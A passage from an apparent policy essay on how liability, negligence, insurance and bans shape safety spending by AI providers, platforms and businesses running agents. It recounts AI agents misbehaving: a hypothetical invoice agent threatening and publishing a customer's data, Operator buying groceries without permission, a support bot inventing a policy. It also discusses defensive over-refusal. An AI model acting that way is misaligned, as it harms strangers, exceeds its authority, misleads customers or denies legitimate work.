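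In one of the more serious cases, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a group of Chinese-speaking operators ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, including US military and government sites. The group's search for security flaws also continued while the operators were away. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group. Such a ban cuts off access to the model, but any crawling software on the group's own servers could still run.

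Stolen keys let attackers get around bans. In one case, criminals took an API key from a company they had hacked and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If the key had expired daily, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. In another case, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. Disabling one key would have cut off a legitimate customer until it got a replacement, and the activist would have switched to another key.

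### The OpenClaw suspensions

In February 2026, Google restricted access to its coding product Antigravity for users who had connected it to OpenClaw. Some of them were paying $250 a month. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" that had overloaded the service, but accepted that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. Several users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, but Google said it had cut off only Antigravity.

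Users complained, and Google relented within days. The blogger DeepakNess quotes a company post from February 27 welcoming users back. In the support thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, a reply on Google's behalf announced an automated unban for all affected accounts. But in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a user reports waiting three weeks and then being told that Google couldn't restore the account.

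Google had a reasonable case for limiting use that its terms prohibited and that slowed the service for others, but a much weaker one for doing so without warning, since nobody was in danger and a day's notice would have let users disconnect OpenClaw. On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting users run OpenClaw on its flat-rate subscriptions but left a pay-as-you-go option, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, but they could keep their agents running.

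Publicity seems to help users regain access. On April 10, Anthropic suspended OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, for "suspicious activity" and restored his access within hours, after his post about the suspension gained attention (Speak, 2026, *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*). Most users don't have his audience. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), an OpenAI customer describes losing several days of work and getting no answer to an appeal, though this is only the customer's account.

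Anthropic lets banned users appeal and publishes the results:

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The first row comes from an earlier report by Anthropic, and the second from the page with the 11.4 million bans. The higher share could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Overturned bans amounted to 0.4 percent of all bans in the first half of 2026, but that isn't the error rate, because most banned users never appealed. For a business whose agent sends its invoices, even a successful appeal can come too late to prevent losses, and the liability cap in its contract lets it recover little of them.

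### Should a warning create a duty to act?

Suppose the customer in the invoice case forwards the first threat to the platform at 9:00 a.m., and the agent publishes the customer's data at 4:00 p.m. In those seven hours, the platform could have found the account, read the log, and paused the agent's messages and posts about that customer while it contacted the business. If those steps take half an hour, there is a strong argument for requiring the platform to take them.

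US law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from what someone else does. But the platform's own software is sending these threats, and after the warning the platform would struggle to argue that further harm was unforeseeable. A negligence claim over the publication would therefore be stronger than one over the first email.

The business should have the clearest duty, since it can disconnect the agent at once and no one else has to guess what the business wants. The provider is in a worse position to help because the email may not show which model wrote it, and disabling the platform's key would stop every agent on the platform. It would be reasonable to require the provider to pass the warning to the platform and to step in if the platform ignored it.

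One objection is that platforms would suspend too many users. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 warnings a month, of which 50 are genuine. Investigating them all at $50 each would cost $50,000. Automatically suspending every reported account would affect 950 innocent users. If a tenth of them left, the platform would lose 95 × $240 = $22,800 in annual fees, which is less than investigating would cost. But if each wrongly suspended business lost $300 of work, together they would lose $285,000. These numbers are invented, but a law that punishes platforms only for failing to act would encourage them to suspend users without investigating. People could also abuse automatic suspension. For example, a debtor who didn't want to pay could report every polite reminder as a threat.

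Overblocking also causes harm that is harder to see. Zhang and Xu argue that people invest less in setting up agents if a site can later shut them out. A legal duty to block would also give a company an excuse to exclude competitors.

The other objection is surveillance. A platform can answer a specific warning by reading one user's log, but a platform that is liable for everything it should have noticed has a reason to read every log. An invoice agent's log contains the names and debts of people who never agreed to have it read. Providers already scan for misuse without such a broad duty, but the duty would give them a reason to scan more.

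The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. A company that stores users' content can lose its protection from liability if it knows something is illegal and doesn't act quickly, but governments can't require it to monitor everything. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automatic detection and user reports for the services the act covers. The act was written for stored content, so it fits the published data better than the threatening emails.

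A platform's duty to stop an agent could follow the same approach. It would begin when the platform received a specific warning with evidence. The platform would then have to investigate, pause only the disputed action, and give the user its reasons and a quick review by a person. Platforms should also have to pay for careless suspensions, because otherwise suspending everyone would remain the cheapest way to comply.

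### Models that users run themselves

A provider can't fulfill a duty of this kind when the user runs the model at home. After the user downloads an open-weight model, their own computer calculates every reply. No request goes to the provider, so it has no key to disable and no log to read after a warning. It can remove the files from its website or end the user's license, but existing copies still work. A skilled user could also remove any remote switch that the provider had built in. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once, so shutting down one machine may not be enough either.

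The user can still turn off the computer, and outside companies can still act. If the invoice agent ran on such a model, the email company could suspend the business's account, and the website's host could take down the customer's data. If the user had rented the machine from a cloud company, that company could shut it down. These companies can act without knowing which model the agent uses, but someone would have to warn each one separately, and the customer would have to work out whom to contact.

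Local models also limit the effect of a provider's ban, because a banned user can move the same instructions, passwords and tools to a model on their own machine. The provider of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release, because it can't withdraw the model from a user who turns out to be dangerous.

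## How each allocation changes what the parties spend on alignment

How much a provider spends on making its model safe before release depends partly on what it expects to pay if the model causes harm. Expected liability also affects how carefully the platform writes the system prompt and whether the business reads its agent's emails. Economists have a standard model of how liability affects spending on precautions.

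### The standard model

Calabresi and Melamed argued in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) that, if efficiency were the only goal, the law should put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act, for example by paying it. They accepted that a society may also care about other things, such as how wealth is distributed.

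*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines *x* as spending on care, *p*(*x*) as the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* as the harm. Society does best by minimizing *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Someone who always pays for the harm they cause faces this same sum, so they choose the right amount of care. A person who is liable for only part of the harm tends to spend too little.

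A party that bears a share *s* of a loss *L* will take an all-or-nothing precaution if its cost *c* is less than *s* × *d* × *L*, where *d* is the amount by which the precaution cuts the probability of harm.

Shavell adds that the idea of a single cheapest avoider applies only when one party can prevent the accident alone. With a user-configured agent, the provider, the platform and the user can each reduce the risk, so the law may have to give all three a reason to act.

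### The invoice case, per agent and per year

The figures here are invented. Suppose an invoice agent has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $40,000 loss, so the expected loss is $2,000. Each party can take one precaution, and the effects add up:

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Cut in risk | Expected saving | Acts if its share of the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Better model training | $200 | 2 points | $800 | 25% |
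| Platform | A confirmation step | $100 | 1.5 points | $600 | 17% |
| Business | Reviewing the agent's messages | $300 | 1 point | $400 | 75% |

Each precaution saves more than it costs, so ideally all three parties would act. Whether they do depends on who bears the loss:

| Who bears the loss | Who acts | Remaining risk | Precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The business, which has only $10,000 | Nobody | 5% | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
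| The business, which can pay in full | Business | 4% | $300 | $1,600 | $1,900 |
| The platform | Platform | 3.5% | $100 | $1,400 | $1,500 |
| The provider | Provider | 3% | $200 | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| All three, in equal thirds | Provider and platform | 1.5% | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| Ideal result | All three | 0.5% | $600 | $200 | $800 |

If the business bears the whole loss, as the terms of service are meant to ensure, the two best precautions are not taken. Splitting the loss equally among the three parties works much better, although the business stops reviewing because its share of the saving is only $133. No split would get all three to act, because the shares of the loss they would each need to bear add up to more than 100 percent.

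In the first row, the business can pay at most $10,000, so a $300 review that cuts the risk by one percentage point saves it only $100.

In practice, the precautions would overlap. If the confirmation step already catches most of what a review would catch, the review might cut the risk by only half a percentage point. It would then save $200 but cost $300, so the best result would be no review.

### What well-set negligence standards change

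Negligence law can get all three parties to act because a party that takes reasonable care owes nothing, while one that doesn't may owe the whole loss. Suppose courts correctly find that reasonable care requires all three precautions. If the provider and the platform act but the business doesn't, the business alone is negligent. It faces a 1.5 percent risk of a $40,000 loss, or an expected $600 a year, so it pays $300 for the review. By the same reasoning, the platform would face $800 if it skipped the confirmation step, and the provider $1,000 if it skipped the training. All three therefore act, and the total cost falls to $800. The customer bears the remaining $200 of expected loss.

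Under strict liability, courts need to know only how much harm occurred, but to set these standards under negligence, they must also work out what each precaution costs and how much it helps. Shavell points out that care a court can't observe can't be part of the standard. A court can easily see whether a platform has a confirmation step, but it would struggle to tell whether a provider's training was good enough. Strict liability gives the provider a reason to improve the training even if a court can't judge it.

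Under negligence, businesses also run too many agents. Suppose an agent is worth $700 a year to a business. The precautions cost $600 and leave $200 of expected harm, so the agent costs $100 more in total than it is worth. The business will still run it, even if its subscription covers all the precautions, because nobody who took care has to pay for the remaining $200 of harm. Under strict liability, the price of the agent would include that $200, and the business would do without it.

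### What bargaining changes

If the parties could bargain freely, it would matter much less who was liable. A business that bore the whole loss would pay the platform more than $100 for a confirmation step worth $600 and pay the provider more than $200 for training worth $800, so all three precautions would again be in place.

Calabresi and Melamed stress how much this assumes, including perfect knowledge and no cost of excluding free riders. A shopkeeper who accepts standard terms for $20 a month can't see the system prompt, let alone negotiate over it. Training is even harder to buy because it improves every agent that uses the model. If training costs $2 million and benefits 10,000 businesses, each business would prefer the others to pay.

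Shavell shows that when customers can see how risky a company's products are, they pay less for the dangerous ones, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without liability. But a person who receives threats from a user's agent is a stranger to the platform and can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one provider sells an AI model to several competing firms and negotiates a fee with each. In this analysis, splitting an existing liability between the provider and the firms doesn't change how much they spend on safety, because the provider charges a higher fee to cover its share.

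This seems to contradict the invoice figures, where equal thirds saved $1,000 compared with putting everything on the business. The results differ because Tsoy's provider and firms negotiate safety spending and the fee together. That assumption is reasonable for a bank buying access to a model, but not for a shopkeeper who clicks "accept".

In Tsoy's model, new liability gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes their business less profitable, which reduces what they invest. The first effect is larger if safety spending can prevent most of the added cost.

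Even without new liability, competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend less than that, because it gets only part of the benefit of a safer model. The economic model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes.

Regulation can also change the bargain in unexpected ways. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety rule for the companies that adapt a model can make the finished product less safe. A small example based on their equations shows how:

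1. Without a rule, the provider and the platform split the revenue equally. Each adds 0.5 units of safety, so the product reaches 1.0.
2. A regulator requires the platform's product to reach 0.9, which looks harmless.
3. The provider now knows that the platform must reach 0.9 even without help, so it adds nothing.
4. The platform does the minimum, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

Requiring the provider to add at least 0.5 brings the product back to 1.0. Laufer and colleagues likewise find that rules for both companies can work better than a rule for only one. Tsoy's model doesn't produce the backfiring effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler assumptions in the earlier paper. Neither model has been tested on real AI companies, but both suggest that a provider may do too little if it can rely on others to make its AI model safe.

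### Users who can't pay, can't be found or aren't worth suing

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people who can't pay for all the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Under strict liability, people with very little money take no care, and care increases with wealth.

Negligence works somewhat better because taking care removes the liability completely. In the invoice case, a business that bears the whole loss under strict liability needs more than $30,000 before a review is worth its cost. Under the well-set negligence standards, it needs only $20,000. A business with $10,000 wouldn't review under either rule.

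In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who can't pay from people who escape liability. Insurance can help with the first problem, and agent identifiers with the second.

Lawsuits also cost money. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. If a customer would have to spend $50,000 on lawyers and replays to recover $40,000, the customer won't sue, and liability gives none of the three parties a reason to act. Rules that make proof cheaper, such as the EU's disclosure orders, can therefore improve safety without changing anyone's share of the loss.

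Uncertainty about the cause can have the same effect. Suppose an operator rotates among three providers' models and keeps no record of which one wrote a threat. Each provider has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, which falls short of the usual more-likely-than-not standard, so none is liable. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. That rule would give each provider a reason to improve its model.

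*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to agents and warns that any party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, the person who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error can't. IMDA similarly expects that if the market allocates the risk, consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up with most of it.

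### Reducing the harm or only the bill

A party's expected cost is the probability of harm times the size of the loss times the party's share of that loss. The party can lower this cost by making harm less likely, which protects the customer, or by reducing its share, which only shifts the cost to someone else.

Suppose the three parties split the loss equally and the provider has already improved its training, so the risk is 3 percent and the platform's expected share is $400. The confirmation step costs the platform $100 and saves it $200. But an indemnity clause that costs $5 per agent could save it the whole $400, if the business can pay. With the clause in place, the platform gains nothing from the confirmation step. Liability rules improve safety much less when the parties can cheaply contract out of them.

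Some changes do prevent harm but cost too much. Suppose a provider is liable for the full loss and earns $50 a year from each invoice agent, which is worth $3,000 to the business using it. The provider can avoid $2,000 of expected liability by training the model to refuse all debt collection. That loses the $2,200 of net benefit the agent would have produced with the three precautions. The provider could charge more instead of refusing, but only if it can tell invoice agents from safer ones.

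An agent that refuses to write threats is better aligned, but if it also refuses to write polite reminders, those extra refusals are usually defensive. A safety test therefore has to count both the harmful acts a change prevents and the legitimate jobs it blocks. Confirmation steps need similar scrutiny, because a business that is asked for approval 80 times a day will probably start approving without reading. The step then protects the platform, which can say the business agreed, more than it protects the customer.

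Unclear standards encourage this sort of excess. Shavell shows that when courts make mistakes about how careful someone was, people may take more care than is ideal, just to be safe. A platform that doesn't know how many approvals a court will expect has a reason to ask for too many.

Liability can also discourage companies from testing for risks, because a platform that never runs a test can say it did not know about them. Courts can reduce this advantage by asking what the platform should have known and by drawing conclusions from missing records. Yao argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or the deployer controlled the logs.

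### What each arrangement rewards

| Arrangement | What it rewards | What it does little for | Likely defensive conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Review by users who have money to lose | Training and safer defaults | Disclaimers, indemnities and low caps |
| Negligence and agency law | Testing, monitoring, logging and approval steps that a court can see | Quality of training that a court can't judge; running fewer agents | Too many approvals; avoiding reports of known risks |
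| Hacking law | Stopping an agent once someone knows about a break-in | Preventing break-ins that nobody intended | Running the browser on the user's computer; staying ignorant |
| Product liability | Training, safer defaults and testing before release | Preventing purely financial losses, in most places | Narrow descriptions of intended use; refusing risky customers |
| Role-based regulation (EU) | Documentation, testing and human oversight, mainly for high-risk uses and the most capable models | Ordinary office agents | Excluding high-risk uses in the terms |
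| Registration | Identity checks, logging and narrower permissions | Training, unless approval depends on how the agent behaves | Refusing small or anonymous users |
| A duty to stop an agent after a warning | Monitoring, fast responses and ways to pause one action | Preventing the first harmful act | Suspending innocent users; reading too many logs |

Terms of service do the least for alignment because they put the loss on the party that would have to spend the most to prevent it. Product liability does the most to encourage alignment training, since the provider can be liable even if no court can say what it should have done differently, but this only works for losses that product law covers. Negligence is the more realistic route in the US for now. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if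 they see AI as socially useful. But he thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. One gives companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure. Immunity on these terms rewards passing the audit, but a company gains little by doing more than the auditor checks. The other is a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. It rewards safety only if companies with worse records must pay more into it.

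### How insurance could help

Insurance can ensure that the customer gets paid and can also change what the insured party does. In the invoice case, full cover would cost $2,000 a year before the insurer's own expenses. If the insurer can check for precautions, it can offer a $400 discount for reviewing messages, which is worth taking because the review costs $300. It can also take $600 off for an agent with a confirmation step and $800 off for a better-trained model.

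These discounts would affect the platform and the provider even if neither was liable. A business would pay $100 more for a safer platform to save $600 on insurance, so platforms would compete to qualify. With all three precautions in place, the premium would fall to $200, and the total cost would be the ideal $800.

But if the insurer can't tell who is careful, it charges everyone the same, and a fully insured business has no financial reason to review anything. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they can't. Compulsory insurance may also keep people with few assets from taking part in an activity.

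Unless insurance is mandatory, the businesses that most need it have the least reason to buy it. A business with $10,000 has an expected loss of only $500 without insurance, but the premium is $2,000. Three-quarters of that premium would cover losses the business could not pay itself.

Insurers can also require audits or particular controls before they offer cover. An insurer might insist that an agent never publish anything without approval, and check the logs after a claim. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would pay for the failures it didn't block, so it would have a good reason to block them. But it would also have a reason to block too much, since its client would bear the cost of a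 lost sale.

### Exclusions and missing data

Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI risks. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing such exclusions. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, believes insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

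*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether they cover it. The wording of exclusions could also cause disputes. If a policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, the insurer would say the exclusion applies to the agent's threats, while the business might answer that the loss arose from an employee's careless choice of settings. A business that loses this argument has to pay the customer itself, and if it has only $10,000, the customer bears most of the loss.

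Insurers have trouble pricing this risk. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Their agents may rarely cause serious losses, or few victims may report them or sue. Watching agents directly would take time, and the provider might replace the model in the meantime. If 1,000 agents ran for a year without a serious claim, an insurer could be 95 percent confident only that each agent's annual risk was below about 0.3 percent. The fair annual premium for a $40,000 loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $120.

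Insurers also need to know which precautions work. Hinton reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If so, insurers can't tell which business has a safe agent by asking the usual questions about passwords and software updates.

### Evidence from other industries

There is good evidence that liability and insurance affect safety in other fields, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the rule.

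Car accidents provide one test of whether liability affects how much care people take, because some US states replaced much of drivers' liability with no-fault insurance. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. But a 2001 study by David Loughran at the research organization RAND found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents. Drivers also risk their own lives, so liability may matter less to them than to a company that faces no physical danger from its agent.

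Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study the effects of changes in states' medical liability laws. They found that limits on joint and several liability reduced complications of labor, while caps on damages for pain and suffering increased them. The limits probably helped because patients could no longer collect everything from a wealthy hospital, so doctors had to answer for more of their own mistakes. For AI agents, this suggests that letting the customer collect the full $40,000 from the provider protects the customer but may make the platform less careful, unless the provider can recover the platform's share.

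Doctors also respond defensively to liability. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that hospital spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5 to 9 percent in states that directly reduced doctors' liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the extra treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients, much as an agent's 80 daily approvals might protect its platform.

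The best evidence on insurance comes from underground fuel tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) analyzed 14 years of records on individual sites. When one state closed a public fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks, owners had to buy private insurance. The study found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks and owners replaced or closed them. An insurer can check a tank's age and material much more easily than how a model will behave after its next update.

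Companies can also respond by moving the risk to other firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could similarly leave its riskiest agents to small platforms with little money.

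### Evidence from AI companies

The direct evidence from AI companies is much weaker. Haykel describes several cases in which companies made changes after an embarrassing failure:

- In 2021, Amazon's assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon quickly blocked similar answers.
- In 2023, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealer's chatbot was soon offline, and new safeguards followed.
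- In 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and many customers cancelled. The company apologized, gave refunds and promised to label AI-written replies.

None of these changes followed a court judgment, so bad publicity and lost customers can be enough to prompt them. But all three failures affected the companies' own customers or sales. A platform whose agent threatens a stranger may get less attention and lose fewer subscribers.

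Character.AI made a bigger change after families sued it over harm to children. In late 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Liability may well have contributed, but the company was also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the effect of the lawsuits alone is unclear. The change also kept younger users away from the product, so it doesn't show that the model itself became safer.

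Spending on safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work, either. OpenAI designed its agent Operator to ask before making purchases, but in February 2025 Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on groceries without permission, Haykel reports. A study of liability would therefore have to measure how often agents cause harm as well as how much companies spend.

No published study appears to have measured whether a change in liability led AI companies to train their models differently or choose safer defaults, or whether it reduced accidents. California's AB 316 has applied only since January 2026, and the EU's new product liability rules are just about to start. Companies don't publish what they spend on alignment for each product. They also often sell the same model everywhere, so a comparison between states or countries could miss the effect.
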